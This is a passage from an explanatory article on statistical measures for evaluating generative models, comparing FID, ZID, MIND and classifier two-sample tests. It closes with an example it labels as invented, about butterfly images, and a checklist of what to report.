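| Skewness: lopsided distributions | ZID | 0.79 | 0.83 |
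| Kurtosis: heavier or lighter tails | ZID | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Separate clusters, with the right mean and covariance | ZID | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Off-manifold: noise in directions where real features hardly vary | Density | 0.93 | 0.76 |

PERMDISP compares how far the points in each set lie from that set's centre. FID's result for linear dependence shows that it detects wrong correlations well, provided they are between Inception features.

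Each of the 12 existing measures had a power of 0.08 or less for at least one of the eight kinds of change, while ZID had a power of 0.70 or more for all eight. An evaluator who is worried about one particular error should use the measure that specializes in detecting it, but ZID is more useful when nobody knows what might be wrong.

Recall can miss absent classes, although it is the measure usually recommended for finding them. In another of Chen's tests, which left out two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the power was 0.93 for FID and 0.86 for coverage but only 0.10 for recall. Vashist and colleagues clearly detected missing ImageNet classes with recall, but they used 50,000 images, whereas Chen used 200.

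FID did badly when the features contracted towards their mean, as they do when a generator loses variety. Chen made 100 pairs of sets, each with one slightly contracted set and one severely contracted set. FID gave the severely contracted set the worse score in only 27 pairs, well below the 50 expected by chance, while ZID did so in all 100.

### How ZID combines its evidence

ZID pools the real and generated points and computes a similarity for every pair. It then adds up the similarities within each set separately. Randomly relabelling the points shows what each total would be if the two sets came from the same distribution.

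If the generated set has only shifted, points lie closer to others from their own set, so both totals are higher than expected. If its spread has changed and the data has many dimensions, the less varied set forms an inner layer and the more varied set an outer one, as Chen explains in *Cursive* (2026). The outer layer is so sparse that many of its points have their nearest neighbours in the inner layer, so the total for the less varied set rises and the total for the more varied set falls.

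MMD, the kernel distance in CMMD, depends only on a weighted sum of the two totals. If the sets are the same size and one total is 30 above its expected value while the other is 30 below, the deviations cancel in the sum and MMD doesn't detect them. The difference between the totals, however, is 60 away from its expected value. ZID uses both the sum and the difference, each divided by its standard deviation under random relabelling.

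It does this for three kinds of similarity. One comes from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours more weight. The other two are Gaussian kernels, a wide one and a narrow one that responds to unusually close pairs. That makes six standardised numbers. For each, ZID looks up the probability r that a normal variable would be at least as extreme, sorts the six probabilities from smallest to largest, and computes

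q = the smallest of 6r₁/1, 6r₂/2, …, 6r₆/6 (or 1, if that is smaller)

score = −log q.

If one probability is 0.001 and the other five are 0.5, q is 0.006 and the score is 5.1. If all six are 0.001, the score is 6.9. One strong signal is therefore enough for a high score, even when the other five are weak.

The six numbers are related, so q isn't a valid p-value. ZID gets a valid one from a permutation test like the one described for covariance divergence, repeating the whole calculation for every random relabelling. When Chen compared real features with other real features 500 times, the test found a difference in 4.8% of cases, close to the 5% expected at that significance level.

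The sign of the difference between the totals can also show whether the generated set varies too much or too little. Chen generated images of one ImageNet class with DiT-XL/2. FID was 40.9 without guidance and 38.4 with very strong guidance, so the two settings look about equally good. Precision was also similar (0.65 and 0.70), but recall fell from 0.81 to 0.07 with guidance. ZID correctly labelled the first set as too spread out and the second as too narrow.

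There are good reasons not to adopt ZID as the standard yet. Chen designed it and helped develop the tests it combines. Chen used pilot runs to set the strength of each change so that the best measure would have high but not perfect power. The strengths are therefore not comparable between rows, and a power of 0.71 for clusters doesn't mean clusters are harder to detect than noise. Every change was made to feature vectors, and ZID, like FID, misses whatever the feature network leaves out.

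ZID's p-values and scores are both hard to use. ZID rejected every setting of DiT-XL/2 with the smallest p-value the test could give, so the p-values couldn't rank the settings. The score can rank them, but it depends on the sample size and has no natural scale. With 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces per set, the score was 0.52 for two batches from the same generator, 627 after mild truncation and 1.4 million after strong truncation.

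### MIND: sorting along random directions

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, propose a simpler replacement for FID, the Monge Inception Distance. It compares whole distributions instead of means and covariances, but only along one direction at a time:

1. Pick a random direction in feature space and project all the real and generated points onto it, so that each point becomes a single number.
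2. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers.
3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for between 100 and 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by 3d, where d is the number of features.

The factor 3d puts MIND on roughly the same scale as FID so that its values look familiar, but the factor has no statistical meaning.

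Comparing sorted values can detect a difference that the Fréchet distance misses. The earlier generator that outputs only −1 and +1 has a Fréchet distance of 0 from a standard normal distribution. Sorting pairs every negative real value with −1 and every positive one with +1, which gives an average squared difference of 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40.

In tests on small ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated generated images from real ones with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND at 5,000 samples also closely followed FID at 50,000. MIND is over 100 times faster to calculate, but when the generator is slow, most of the time saved probably comes from generating fewer images.

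Berthet and colleagues also tried to fool both metrics. They took 4,096 copies of one picture and made invisible changes to the pixels so that the copies' features would match the mean and covariance of real features. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value and MIND to 31.1%. MIND is harder to fool, but its score still fell by more than two thirds even though every image looked the same.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the main weakness of random directions. If two distributions differ in only a few of many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the difference, so finding it takes a great many directions. In Chen's tests, MIND detected a shift well (0.93) but a 5% contraction poorly (0.18). Those tests used 200 images, far fewer than MIND is meant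 for. MIND seems most useful for following a training run with little computation, and it works with any feature network.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Zhang's use of boosted trees on tables is an example of a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the general method in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The evaluator labels real samples 0 and generated ones 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy on n held-out samples is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out samples, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

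The same approximation gives the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, the power is about 35% with 1,000 held-out samples and 99% with 10,000. Small samples also reduce power by leaving the classifier less data to learn from. In Chen's further tests with 200 samples per set, the test had a power between 3% and 30% when the classifier was a small neural network.

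The classifier's accuracy is easy to understand, and its predictions can also help locate the generator's errors. The images it most confidently classifies as fake are worth inspecting, and in tabular data, the columns it relies on show where the generator goes wrong.

However, the test is too sensitive to rank image generators when it is run on raw pixels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that it reached near-perfect accuracy for every GAN they tried, whether the pictures were good or bad, because all of the GANs left faint checkerboard patterns. The test produced usable rankings when it used features from a pretrained network instead.

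An accuracy of 50% is also weaker evidence of a match between real and generated samples than it seems. Bischoff and colleagues show that the test can miss a real difference when there are too few samples or the classifier is badly chosen. Rafi and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and used the result from the most accurate one. They note that even an ideal classifier couldn't separate real images from slightly altered copies, so a generator that memorises its training images can pass. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest running the test twice, once against the training images and once against held-out ones. The two results should be similar if the generator hasn't memorised.

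### One better score or several

A single score lets readers compare a new model with older ones and prevents an author from leaving out scores that look bad. Such omissions can be more misleading than they may seem. If two generators are equally good and someone computes eight unrelated scores for both, each generator has a 99.6% chance of winning on at least one, so either author could publish a table that shows their model ahead.

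Comparability is the weaker argument, at least for FID, because published values depend on resizing software, sample size and seeds. People are also more likely to train on a target if it is the only one everyone agrees on, with the results seen when models were post-trained on Inception features.

Generators fail in different ways, so it helps to report several scores. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of several diffusion models at every denoising step. This generally improved the likelihood that the model assigned to real images, but it didn't consistently improve FID. Whether averaging seems to justify running the extra models therefore depends on which score is measured.

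No improved formula can remove this problem, because combining errors into a single number requires deciding how many broken wings count as much as one wrong correlation, and that depends on how the model will be used. Using several measures is better, but only if the evaluator chooses them before seeing any results.

Psychologists call this preregistration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes it as publicly declaring the hypotheses, experiments and analysis before running them. Readers can then see whether the final paper left anything out. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), four machine-learning researchers saw value in limiting the choices made after seeing the results, such as which measure to report. One objected that the best measure can be hard to name beforehand and might be found only during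 the work.

The evaluator can try out measures on an older generator or on deliberately damaged real data, then settle on a list before scoring the models being evaluated. If a better measure turns up later, the evaluator can report it alongside all the original measures and label it a late addition. FID can stay on the list only for comparison with older work.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A museum has 20,000 photographs of one butterfly species and can't release them. A publisher wants generated pictures for a field guide, and an ecologist wants them to study how wing-spot size depends on wing length.

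Before anyone scores a generator, the publisher and the ecologist each set a limit on the errors they will accept. The publisher accepts visible faults, such as a missing antenna, in at most 5% of images. The ecologist accepts an error of at most 0.05 in the slope of a regression of spot size on wing length, both measured in standard deviations. Half the photographs serve as the reference, in which the slope is 0.60, and the other half provide the baseline. The museum trains both generators three times on the reference half. The table gives averages over the three runs, and the generators rank in the same order in every run.

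| Measure | Other half of the photographs | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, 10,000 images | 3.0 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Images with a visible fault, of 500 | 0.4% | 2% | 15% |
| Regression slope (reference 0.60) | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Covariance divergence, correlation form | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The publisher should take generator A. Each picture stands alone in the guide, so it doesn't matter that large wings and large spots rarely occur together, and an editor can throw out the few faulty images.

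The ecologist should take generator B, because with generator A they would wrongly conclude that spot size hardly depends on wing length. Generator B's slope is off by 0.03. This error is within the limit, although it is larger than the difference between the two halves of the real data, so a test with enough images would detect it. The program that measures wings may measure malformed ones incorrectly, so the ecologist removes the faulty images and repeats the regression. If the slope stays at 0.57, generator B is fit for this analysis, though not necessarily for one that includes another variable, such as wing colour.

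Each generator ranks first in two of the four rows, so averaging their ranks would produce a tie and help neither user. Neither generator passes for a use that needs both sound wings and the right slope.

### What to report

- The intended use, the errors that would spoil it, the limit for each, and when the evaluator fixed them.
- The reference set, the number of real and generated samples, and whether the generator trained on the reference set.
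- The feature network and its version, the resizing software, the image format, and settings such as k or the kernel width.
- Any pretrained network that took part in training the generator, including one inside a discriminator or a loss.
- The real-against-real value of every score.
- The number of training runs and sampling seeds, the spread of the results, and how the authors chose the checkpoint and the guidance strength.
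- Every measure on the original list, including those that favour the other model, with later additions marked.
- Random samples, the number inspected and the number with faults.
- The result of the intended task next to the result with real data, or a statement that nobody ran it.
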